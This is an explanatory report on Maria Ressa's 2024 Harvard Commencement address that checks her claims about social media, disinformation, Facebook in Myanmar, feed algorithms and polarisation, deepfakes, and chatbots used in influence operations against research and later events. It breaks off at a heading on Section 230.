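# Maria Ressa's 2024 Harvard Commencement address on technology and truth

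## The speaker, the ceremony and what she asked of the graduates

On 23 May 2024 the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa gave the principal address at Harvard University's 373rd Commencement, its annual degree ceremony. She argued that social media and artificial intelligence are destroying the shared facts on which democracy depends, and she asked the graduates to help fight this. Much of her advice came from her work at Rappler, the Philippine news site she co-founded in 2012 and still runs. She had won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, jointly with the Russian journalist Dmitry Muratov, for defending freedom of expression, and she was on bail when she spoke at Harvard.

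### Rappler, Duterte and the court cases

Ressa was born in Manila in 1963, moved to the United States as a child, graduated from Princeton in 1986 and made her career in Southeast Asia. According to Harvard Gazette's *Maria Ressa named 2024 Commencement speaker* (2024), she opened CNN's bureaus in Manila and Jakarta and later managed nearly 1,000 journalists at ABS-CBN, the largest news organisation in the Philippines.

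Rappler's conflict with the state dates from the presidency of Rodrigo Duterte, who took office on 30 June 2016 and began a violent anti-drug campaign. Rappler reported on the killings from the first day. In December 2026, Ressa told the International Criminal Court in The Hague that Rappler had used internal police records to count an average of 33 killings a night between 2016 and 2018. The police put the total at 6,256 by 2022, and human rights groups say it could be as high as 30,000. Duterte is now on trial at the court for crimes against humanity and denies the charges, as Cole reported in *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies* (2026). Ressa was the first prosecution witness. Questioned by Duterte's lawyer, she agreed that she had not witnessed or covered any of the killings herself. She answered that reporting by several news organisations supports the figures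 and that Rappler had checked deaths against police logs (Geronimo, *Maria Ressa*, 2026).

At Harvard she described the online abuse and prosecutions that this reporting brought on. She received 90 hate messages an hour in 2016 (in The Hague she said 98), and the prosecutions began about a year later. In 2019 police arrested her twice in about a month, and she posted bail eight times in about three months. She eventually faced ten arrest warrants, and the possible sentences at one point added up to more than a century. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Maria Ressa will speak her troubled mind* (2024), she said the authorities had refused her permission to travel four or five times before the Nobel Prize. She had to ask the Philippine Supreme Court for permission to attend the ceremony.

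Ressa told the graduates that she and Rappler had paid more in bail and bonds than Imelda Marcos, the widow of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, who, she added, "was convicted for corruption". That 2018 graft conviction still stood when Ressa spoke in May 2024, but the Supreme Court overturned it in September 2026, as Sarabia reported in *Supreme Court reverses Imelda Marcos' graft conviction, acquits her in 7 cases* (2026).

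Ressa's own cases have mostly ended too. The largest threat to Rappler was a 2018 order to close it. The corporate regulator ruled that the site had broken a constitutional ban on foreign control of the media by issuing financial instruments called depositary receipts to the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic investor. The Court of Appeals threw out the order in August 2024, less than three months after the speech. The Global Filipino Magazine's *Rappler cleared as Supreme Court terminates landmark ownership dispute* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers gave up their challenge and that the Supreme Court declared the matter closed on 20 January 2026.

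That leaves a conviction for cyber libel, meaning libel committed through a computer. It concerns a 2012 article about a sports utility vehicle that, Rappler reported, Wilfredo Keng had lent to Chief Justice Renato Corona. A Manila court convicted Ressa and the former Rappler researcher Reynaldo Santos in 2020, an appeal failed in 2022, and they face up to six years and nine months in prison. In March 2026 the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the state, asked the Supreme Court to acquit them because the charge was filed too late, according to GMA News' *OSG pushes for acquittal of Maria Ressa, Reynaldo Santos*. Rappler republished the article in 2014, Keng discovered it in 2016, and prosecutors filed the charge in early 2019, but a Supreme Court ruling in another case allows only one year. The court affirmed that limit in April 2026 and counted it from discovery, according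 to Tinsay (2026) in *SC upholds one-year prescription period for cyber libel*, so by that count the charge came roughly two years late.

The appeal was still pending in spring 2026, and neither Cole nor Geronimo mentions a decision in covering her December testimony. Sources disagree on whether any other case remains open. *Key Case Against Maria Ressa and Rappler Comes to an End* (2026), from the International Center for Journalists, also lists criminal tax proceedings. But the International Press Institute (IPI) dates her last tax acquittal to September 2023 and counts 22 of 23 cases as finished, with cyber libel the only charge left. IPI's account is more specific and probably right.

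### Why Harvard chose her

Claudine Gay, who resigned as Harvard's president in January 2024, had invited Ressa, so the interim president, Alan Garber, explained the choice. He said that Ressa "embodies Veritas", Harvard's motto and the Latin word for truth, and praised her commitment to free expression and her fight against disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose).

Harvard Magazine's *Maria Ressa Named Harvard Commencement Speaker* relates her selection to earlier Commencements. In 2017 Harvard gave an honorary degree to Mark Zuckerberg, the co-founder of Facebook. Several later speakers worried about the internet's effect on public life. Angela Merkel asked in 2019 whether people were setting the rules for technology or technology for people, and Jacinda Ardern called in 2022 for responsible algorithms. In the magazine's view, Ressa brought front-line experience,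 much of it gained at high personal risk. In her address, Ressa reminded the audience that Zuckerberg had "stood at this podium" seven years earlier and that Harvard had "played a role in getting us here".

In an interview before the ceremony, Ressa said she had accepted to see what the Class of 2024 wanted and where it would go. She said she had never felt bleaker, even during her years of fighting Duterte. Some of the class walked out in protest before she spoke. Rappler (2024) reported that those who stayed gave her a standing ovation. Harvard made her an honorary Doctor of Laws.

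### Two versions of the speech

Ressa's speech as delivered differs from her prepared text in its lessons, some figures and its remarks on the campus protests. Harvard Magazine published a transcript of the delivered speech, Ressa's *Maria A. Ressa, LL.D. '24, Harvard Commencement Address 2024* (2024). The prepared text survives in a repost on a Chinese website, Ressa's *Maria Ressa在哈佛大学2024年毕业典礼上的演讲* (2024). The repost very likely came from a Harvard Gazette page, because it includes a Harvard staff photographer's credit and an introduction that nearly repeats the subheading of the Gazette's news story, but the exact wording of the prepared text still depends on the accuracy of this copy.

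The transcript is a better guide than the prepared text to what Ressa said that day, but it is imperfect. It gives "the eye of social media" where the prepared text has "the AI of social media", almost certainly a mishearing. It also omits her joke that Harvard was giving her a heart attack, which a colleague who was there reported in a Rappler newsletter. News reports mixed the two versions. Harvard Gazette's *Choose bravely, Ressa tells Harvard grads* (2024) quotes her as saying that people achieve little alone "no matter how bright or talented you are", which is the wording of the prepared text. In the transcript she says "no matter how much of a superstar you are".

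### The three lessons

The lessons in Ressa's prepared text were "draw the line", "live the golden rule" and "be vulnerable". When she spoke, she changed the first two to "choose your best self" and "turn crisis into opportunity". Both ideas had appeared in the prepared text as passing remarks.

Ressa asked the graduates to "choose your best self." She said the prosecutions had taught her that people do not know who they are until something tests them. She argued that character is the sum of small choices and that people are good at excusing the bad ones, so someone who has never settled what matters may wake up one day and dislike the person they have become. She advised the graduates to decide early, to know their values as well as their goals, and to ask themselves how important power is and how much money would make them happy. She also told them that the only thing they can control is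 themselves.

The prepared version was blunter: "Draw the line: on this side you're good; on this side, you're evil." In it, Ressa told the graduates to choose their values while still in their seats, because the test would come and they needed to have set their limits beforehand. She had used the phrase before, in her commencement address at Ateneo de Manila University, *Draw the line; embrace your fear; and build your community* (2023). Without it, the advice was less practical, because people can check whether they crossed a line they had set much more easily than whether they have been their best self.

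The second lesson draws the most on Rappler's experience. During what Ressa called their darkest times, its founders imagined the worst things that could happen to the company, worked out how they would respond to each and drilled the staff. They also agreed to be "punching bags," as she put it, because they did not want to tear down the courts or the government. The four co-founders made a pact that only one of them could be afraid at a time, so they took turns. Ressa said things turned out much better than the scenarios they had imagined.

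The story is a good account of how a small organisation stays steady under pressure. It is a weaker example of opportunity, because Rappler survived the crisis but the story includes no gain that came from it. The drills were only part of the reason Rappler survived. Appeal judges also rejected the closure order, and a later government's lawyers stopped defending it. Those rulings make the decision to spare the judiciary look wise in hindsight, since Rappler later needed the courts to work, but they don't prove that restraint won the case.

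In the prepared text, Ressa used the same restraint to illustrate the golden rule of treating others as you would want them to treat you. She wrote that she had buried her anger and given her fellow Filipinos the benefit of the doubt, even those who had stayed silent, because she knew what fear could do. She then asked protesters in keffiyehs whether they had put themselves in the place of a student in a yarmulke, or of an administrator new to such a crisis. These questions applied the lesson most directly to her audience, but she left them out at the podium. She returned to the rule in her January 2025 speech *Hope Comes from Action*.

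Before her last lesson, Ressa said that she had always believed in human goodness but that technology now rewards the worst in people, and that the way back begins with compassion. She used the South African word *ubuntu*, which she translated as "I am, because we are". She described it as going beyond empathy, which means stepping into another person's shoes, to a deeper faith in that person and a sense that one's own existence depends on a community. She said that nobody can reach it without lowering their shield.

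Ressa asked the graduates to "be vulnerable". In every relationship and every negotiation, she argued, someone has to drop their defences first, and then others follow. "Let that person be you," she told them. She said this builds the strongest bonds, restores trust and lets people find creative answers to problems that had seemed hopeless. She told no story to support this, though the prepared text had one. In 2008, before Rappler existed, she and her future co-founder Glenda Gloria took ten days to negotiate the release of three of their journalists from Abu Sayyaf, a group notorious for beheading captives. But that story is about two colleagues learning to trust each other under pressure. It does not show that an opponent will answer openness with openness, which is the harder part of the claim, and Ressa did not say what to do when the other side stays defensive.

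### "Welcome to the battlefield"

Ressa closed by telling the graduates that they were standing on the rubble of the old world and needed the courage to imagine and build a better one. She said the war was not only in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine but also "in your pocket", meaning on the phone. She told them that nobody would accomplish much alone and said, "So, Class of 2024, welcome to the battlefield. Join us." In the prepared text, she ended more gently by speaking of the kindness of strangers, asking the graduates not to be cynical and congratulating them.

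Graduates could have acted on some of Ressa's advice the next morning. Anyone can write down the limits they will not cross before a job tests them, and a team in any line of work can list its worst cases and rehearse them. A few people who trust each other could make the pact on fear. Graduates could also make the first concession in a quarrel, which had an obvious use at Harvard that week. Rappler's newsletter quotes a university official who liked the speech because it defended protest while asking both sides to lower their shields.

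Ressa was vague about how graduates should fight for democracy. She told them that if they did not fight for it now there would be little left for them to lead, but she named no organisation to join and no habit to change, and she never said who "us" was. Her one specific political demand, a change to American internet law, was a job for legislators. She was more definite in the prepared text, where she told graduates to "move away from the performative online world", and in the interview, where she spoke of building "communities of action" away from the internet. In the delivered speech, she warned graduates that they could no longer be sure the person they were communicating with was human, and a few minutes later asked them to be the first to trust. Either of her more definite suggestions would have helped with this difficulty, because trusting first is far easier face to face.

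Ressa's own history also offers a more practical example of solidarity than her speech did. She didn't mention Rappler's international legal team or the Hold the Line Coalition, in which more than 80 organisations campaigned for Rappler and for her. Explaining how that coalition worked would have taught graduates more about what people can do together, beyond being brave and open with one another, than the word ubuntu did.

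## The argument that social media destroys shared facts

Ressa made her causal argument in parts across the address. Social media companies, she said, make money by holding people's attention and using their data to target them, a business she called an "outrage economy". Their recommendation algorithms, which select and order the posts each user sees, therefore favour whatever stirs up fear and anger. Lies do this better than facts, so they spread faster. Ressa connected this to politics with a formula she has repeated for years: "Without facts, you can't have truth. Without truth, you can't have trust." Without all three, she said, there is no shared reality, rule of law or democracy, and people cannot begin to solve problems like climate change. Voters then elect illiberal leaders, who crush institutions at home and form alliances abroad.

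Much of the wording comes from Ressa's *Nobel Lecture* (2021), which explained the first steps of the argument more fully. In Oslo she borrowed Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for companies that collect people's private experiences, organise them with AI and sell the result to the highest bidder. She argued that the debate about content moderation, meaning which posts to remove, starts too late, because the real damage happens "upstream" in the algorithms that amplify posts. At Harvard she said the harm was "by design, for profit" but explained little of this. She compared social media to an atom bomb in both speeches. In Oslo she used the comparison to propose that the world build new institutions, as it did after Hiroshima, while at Harvard she used it only to convey the scale of the damage.

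The weakest step in Ressa's formula is from truth to trust, since many leaders who lie have followers who trust them completely. She gave a better version in an interview before the ceremony, telling the Harvard Gazette that information operations aim to make people doubt everything, because people who trust nothing don't act. But believing a lie is a different harm from believing nothing, and a study designed to detect one can easily miss the other.

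### The Philippines as a test case

Ressa's main example was her own country, the Philippines, a nation of 110 million people that she called "social media's petri dish". She said that for six years Filipinos spent more time online and on social media than anyone else in the world, while people with power and money exploited the design of American platforms. Tactics that worked on Filipinos then went to the United States.

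In Ressa's own case, the hate messages came first. They included death threats, insults about her looks and voice, and claims that she was both a CIA agent and a communist. Disinformation networks spread the underlying story that journalists are criminals, so part of the public had already heard the accusation by the time the prosecutions began. She had made the same case in a lecture at Harvard soon after the Nobel announcement, where, according to the Harvard Gazette (2021), she described how Duterte's government had used social media to silence opponents and distort the public's view of reality.

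This is good evidence that a government can use platforms to prepare the public for the prosecution of a critic. It is weaker evidence about recommendation algorithms, because hate messages sent directly to a journalist reach her without one. Algorithms matter to how far the accusations spread among people who had never heard of her, but Ressa gave no figures for that.

The claim that the tactics moved from Manila to America is less well supported. Ressa's example was the Russian campaign around the 2016 election, but Russian accounts were already posting to Americans before Duterte took office at the end of June that year. Her Nobel lecture gave a better example, a Chinese operation that Facebook took down in September 2020. It had used AI-generated photos to create fake accounts for the American election, and had also promoted the Marcos family and attacked Rappler. The same operation was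 working in both countries at once, which is worrying even if the tactics weren't tested in the Philippines first.

Ressa told the graduates that the inability to listen she had seen at home was now affecting them too. She said students and administrators faced "insidious Information Operations online that are dividing generations", meaning coordinated efforts to sway or silence people. She gave no evidence in the speech but said Rappler would document the operations and publish in the next couple of weeks. Her listeners therefore could not judge how much of the anger on campus came from manipulation and how much from real disagreement about a war.

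Ressa criticized Facebook and Zuckerberg most harshly. She quoted the company's old motto, "Move fast, break things", and said that it "broke democracy". She also called Zuckerberg more powerful than Duterte, arguing that Duterte crushed the institutions of one country while Zuckerberg and other "tech bros" control the world. The comparison works for reach but less well for coercion, since Duterte's government could arrest her and Zuckerberg could not.

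### The 126 million Americans

Ressa said that in 2016 "126 million Americans were targeted by Russian disinformation". The number is Facebook's estimate of how many people may have had at least one post from the Internet Research Agency in their feed over about two years, which is a much looser measure than how many were targeted. The agency was a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as Americans. Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told a Senate hearing that the company's estimates relied on modelling rather than actual counts, as Fortune (2017) reported. In his written testimony, Stretch estimated that about 29 million people received posts directly from the agency's pages. The others may have seen something because a friend liked or shared it. He estimated that the agency's posts made up about one in 23,000 items in the News Feed.

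A post can also appear in someone's feed without changing their mind. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds between April and November 2016. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user had about four Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

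Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's positions on issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The data are observational and limited to Twitter, so they cannot rule out an effect on Facebook, and they do not cover the hacking of political opponents' files. Still, given these results, the Russian posts on Twitter are unlikely to have changed many votes.

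The same researchers suggest that a foreign campaign may succeed by provoking a reaction in the target country, such as a loss of faith in elections, even if its posts persuade nobody. That is close to Ressa's view that the aim is distrust. But it also makes her use of the figure awkward, because telling an audience that Russia targeted 126 million Americans makes the campaign sound far more powerful than the evidence suggests.

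### Whether lies travel faster than facts

Ressa has much better evidence for her claim that social media spreads "lies faster than facts". *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) covers stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. About 3 million people tweeted these stories more than 4.5 million times. The tweets formed about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that followed it.

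True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. Popular accounts do not explain the gap, because the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and were less active. Bots do not explain it either, because they sped up true and false news equally.

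Juul and Ugander reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader simply because they are large. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, almost all of the structural differences disappeared. As Ugander explained in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, a false story is more likely to reach 100 people, but a true story that also reaches 100 people will have spread in much the same way. False news therefore differs mainly in being more infectious. Ressa's claim still holds, though "further" would be a safer word than "faster".

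The reanalysis matters more for choosing remedies. Because lies do not spread through unusually long chains, flagging long chains would slow true news just as much as false news, and so would restraining accounts with huge followings. Ugander preferred to make each person less likely to pass on a falsehood, for example by prompting people to think about accuracy before they share.

Neither paper supports Ressa's further claim that the platforms produce this result by design. Vosoughi and colleagues attributed the difference to human choices and suggested novelty as one reason, because the false stories were measurably newer to the people who retweeted them. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust, but they don't report a difference in anger, which is central to Ressa's account. Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until early 2016, so for most of the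 study period false stories had the advantage without much help from a ranking algorithm. The true stories in the data may not be typical of everyday reporting, because fact-checkers choose claims that are already in dispute.

### Facebook and the genocide in Myanmar

Ressa spoke of "genocide in Myanmar, fueled by Facebook, according to the UN and Meta itself". Meta is Facebook's parent company. In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. When Ressa spoke, the International Court of Justice had not yet decided whether this was legally genocide. On 19 November 2026 the court ruled that it was, the first time it had found a state responsible for committing genocide, as AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The vote was nine to six, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling,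 explained*, a guide to the judgment.

UN investigators said nearly what Ressa attributed to them, but were more cautious in writing than in speech. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who led the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said at a press briefing that social media's role there had been a "determining" one and that it had added substantially to public acrimony and conflict (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). Six months later, the mission's report (2018) called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective", but said that others still had to examine how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. In its fuller findings, the mission had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had raised tensions and helped create a climate in which people might be more receptive to calls for violence.

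Two months before Ressa's speech, the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for prosecutions, also described a covert network of Facebook pages that the army ran. The IIMM (2024) says the network systematically spread hate speech against the Rohingya at the time of the 2017 attacks. Its investigators found 10,485 items containing hate speech posted on 43 pages from July to December 2017, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Most of the pages had no visible link to the army, and some were about celebrities and popular culture. Facebook removed the pages in August 2018, a year after the worst of the violence began.

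The International Court of Justice's judgment in the genocide case *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has a section on Facebook and treats anti-Rohingya hate speech as one of the factors relevant to inferring genocidal intent. However, the judges held by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The court did not decide what Facebook was responsible for, because the defendant was a state.

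Ressa was wrong to say that Meta had admitted that Facebook fuelled a genocide in Myanmar. In 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. Warofka (2018), writing for the company in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, said that before that year "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite offline violence. The company was admitting only that it had failed to stop other people, and BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) attributed the intent to "a minority of users".

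Amnesty International concluded in its 2022 report on Meta and the Rohingya that the company's algorithms and pursuit of profit had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities, and that Meta knew its systems were spreading anti-Rohingya content. If Ressa had cited Amnesty instead of Meta, her sentence would have been accurate and would have directly supported her argument about design. Hate posts were still a problem in 2026, when Human Rights Myanmar monitored more than 600 of them on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Half of those on Facebook disappeared during the monitoring, but most of the others stayed up even after the group reported them and appealed.

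### How many people live under autocracy

Ressa cited two figures on the state of democracy in succession, and *Maria Ressa to Harvard graduates* (Tagala, 2024) reported them together, but they come from different indices. Her statement that the "global democracy index fell to its lowest level ever" in 2023 matches the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, whose world average dropped to 5.23 out of 10, the lowest since the index began in 2006. Her figure of 71 percent for people living under autocratic rule comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. Her prepared text had 72 percent, V-Dem's figure for the previous year.

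The two sources disagree widely on the second statement, though listeners could easily have assumed that one source supported both. By the Economist Intelligence Unit's count, only 39 percent of people lived under authoritarian rule in 2023. Much of the gap comes from how the two define autocracy. V-Dem includes many countries that hold elections but do not meet its standards for a free and fair contest. Since the late 2010s these have included India, which has nearly a fifth of the world's population. The Economist Intelligence Unit calls India a flawed democracy.

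Both measures worsened slightly in 2024, when the Economist Intelligence Unit's average fell to 5.17 and V-Dem's share rose to 72 percent, so Ressa was right about the direction. But the figures are weak evidence about social media, because China makes up a large part of V-Dem's 71 percent. It was a one-party state long before Facebook existed and has blocked the site since 2009.

### Whether feeds make people more polarised

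Ressa told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithms of the platforms that distribute news had "created" polarization. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) tested part of this claim in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The political posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other side, and users did not prefer them. This strongly supports the early part of Ressa's argument, at least on one platform.

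It is harder to show that such a feed changes people. Around the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta on several large experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content. The chronological feed did not significantly change polarization on either platform. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on attitudes.

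These results cast serious doubt on the word "created", but a weaker claim could still be true. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiments, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one. Switching to chronological order also changes many things at once. If people see less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources, the effects could cancel out.

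Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 American campaign, they recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved those posts up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The change was about two points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as Americans' feelings had shifted over three years.

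Another experiment on X does not fully support either side. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions on several political questions more conservative, but switching it off did not have the opposite effect, probably in part because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. Neither change significantly affected how people felt about the opposing party.

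That may also help explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram, where most people had used the algorithmic feed for years before the experiments began. A short experiment can miss lasting damage, but that doesn't show there was any, and American polarization was growing well before social media. There is much better evidence that feeds can make hostility worse than that they created it. The reranking experiment also gives a more hopeful meaning to Ressa's phrase "by design", since moving the most hostile posts down the feed made people a little less hostile.

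## The warnings about AI and the demand to regulate technology companies

AI takes up very little of the address. Ressa named generative AI once and gave one sentence each to deepfakes and chatbots, then turned to staff cuts at the platforms, falling traffic to news sites and American internet law. The Harvard Gazette still opened its report with misinformation "fueled by AI and social media", which was fair because Ressa doesn't treat the two as separate subjects. In her prepared text, she refers to "the AI of social media or generative AI", using the first term for recommendation algorithms. In her account, chatbots and deepfakes continue a harm that social media feeds began.

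She had held this view for at least a year. In May 2023, she said that earlier AI had weaponised fear, anger and hate, and that chatbots would weaponise intimacy, as Dancel (2023) reported in *Releasing AI into the wild 'like open-sourcing the Manhattan Project'*.

Ressa is right to call recommendation algorithms AI, since they run on machine learning. But a feed selects from what people have already posted, while a chatbot writes something new. This difference affects who is legally responsible for the result, and Ressa did not discuss it at Harvard.

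### Deepfakes

"Because of deep fakes, you can't trust your eyes and ears," Ressa said, in a year when about half the world was due to vote. Many people expected the American presidential race to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Deepfakes did appear, but they had less effect than people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of their cases, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections.

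A more dangerous kind of fake appeared in October 2025, when a false news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election days before the vote. She won by a landslide.

By the 2026 American midterms, campaigns were making AI ads themselves. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 by May, 20 of them first shown since the start of April. Conservative or Republican sponsors paid for 70 percent, and just under half carried a notice that AI had helped make them (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). In September the count reached at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). These totals include any ad with AI visuals, so many were not deepfakes.

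Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. But one victory in a good year for Democrats is weak evidence, and Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

Ressa's sentence was also about trust, which election results hardly measure. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared voters would begin to doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. In the best test of a related danger, *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) asked more than 15,000 Americans about politicians who dismissed true scandals as misinformation. The excuse won back some support when people had read about the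 scandal, but it largely failed when they had seen it on video. The researchers ran those experiments before convincing fake video was cheap to make, so video may now be a weaker safeguard.

In tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the center also found chatbots would still produce fake election images in October 2026.

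More than 30 American states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political ads by June 2026, most commonly requiring a label, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). There was still no federal rule in October, when the number of known AI ads had passed 200 (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026). Labels identify ads as artificial but don't help viewers who have stopped believing unlabelled ads.

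### Chatbots that pass for people

Ressa's warning that "you can't trust that the person you're communicating with is even human" has held up best. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy young person fluent in internet slang, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction. The model could pass easily, but only if someone set it up to do so, as anyone running an information operation would.

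Outside the laboratory, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum over several months, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators, who found out from the researchers, revealed this in 2025.

OpenAI described more hostile uses in October 2026. According to Ahmed, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, then placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. They deceived editors, whose job includes knowing who their contributors are. The Record reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) that a Russian operation also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. It ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know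 whom they worked for, and some of its claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranians' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention. The operations got results through older methods, such as pitching articles and renting an office, and used AI to do the writing.

Chatbots can also persuade people who know they are talking to an AI. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a model argue for Kamala Harris with likely Trump voters before the 2024 election. Their view of her improved by about four points on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points. In *The levers of political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 77,000 British participants to find out what makes models persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their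 answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the message to the individual made it only slightly more persuasive.

That weakens Ressa's explanation, though not the case for her alarm. She told the graduates that "our biology is hacked" through emotion and microtargeting. These chatbots changed minds with what looked like information, some of it false, and learning to distrust outrage would not have protected people against it.

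### Fewer safety staff

Ressa said that Elon Musk "fired" Twitter's trust and safety team after buying the company, and that Meta and Google had cut some of their staff, leaving fewer safety measures to protect voters in 2024. She exaggerated the cuts at Twitter, now X. Figures that Australia's online safety regulator obtained from the company show that it cut its trust and safety staff by about 30 percent worldwide and its safety engineers by 80 percent. The engineering cuts are more worrying because engineers build the systems that find coordinated accounts.

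The larger retreat came after the elections and resulted more from policy choices than from a shortage of staff. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of notes written by users, loosened its rules on hateful speech and limited automatic enforcement to the most serious violations. That September, Google's YouTube said it would offer a way back to creators it had banned under since-dropped rules on COVID-19 and election misinformation.

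Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 partly support both sides. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half, while bullying and violent content on Facebook rose slightly. The figures don't show the collapse that Ressa's language suggests, but they come from the company and cover only the first months after it narrowed its rules. They also count only posts that break the rules, so they leave out any that the narrower rules now allow.

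### Less news in the feed

At the podium, Ressa said only that "big tech is choking traffic to news sites". In her prepared text, she wrote that Meta decided in January 2023 to choke this traffic, which then fell by 50 to 85 percent in six months, and that Google's new AI search, announced the week before, meant a loss of "at least 30-40%".

The Meta figure is high but plausible for some sites. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that visits from Facebook to news sites fell by 48 percent in 2023 and by 67 percent over two years. The prepared text blurs the difference between visits from Facebook and a site's total traffic.

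Ressa stated the Google figure as fact when it was a forecast, but it turned out to be close. Nic Newman's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, reports Chartbeat data showing that search traffic from Google to publishers fell by 33 percent worldwide in the year to November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States. AI summaries probably don't explain all of the decline, but they clearly contribute. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits with a summary and 15 percent of visits without one.

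People who read a summary instead of clicking through to the story may still learn what the reporter found, but the newsroom that paid the reporter loses the visit and the advertising revenue or possible subscription that comes with it. Over time, this leaves less reporting to summarise. Ressa comes close to this point in her prepared text, where she says that direct traffic alone cannot sustain most digital news sites, but she left that out when she spoke.

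### Section 230

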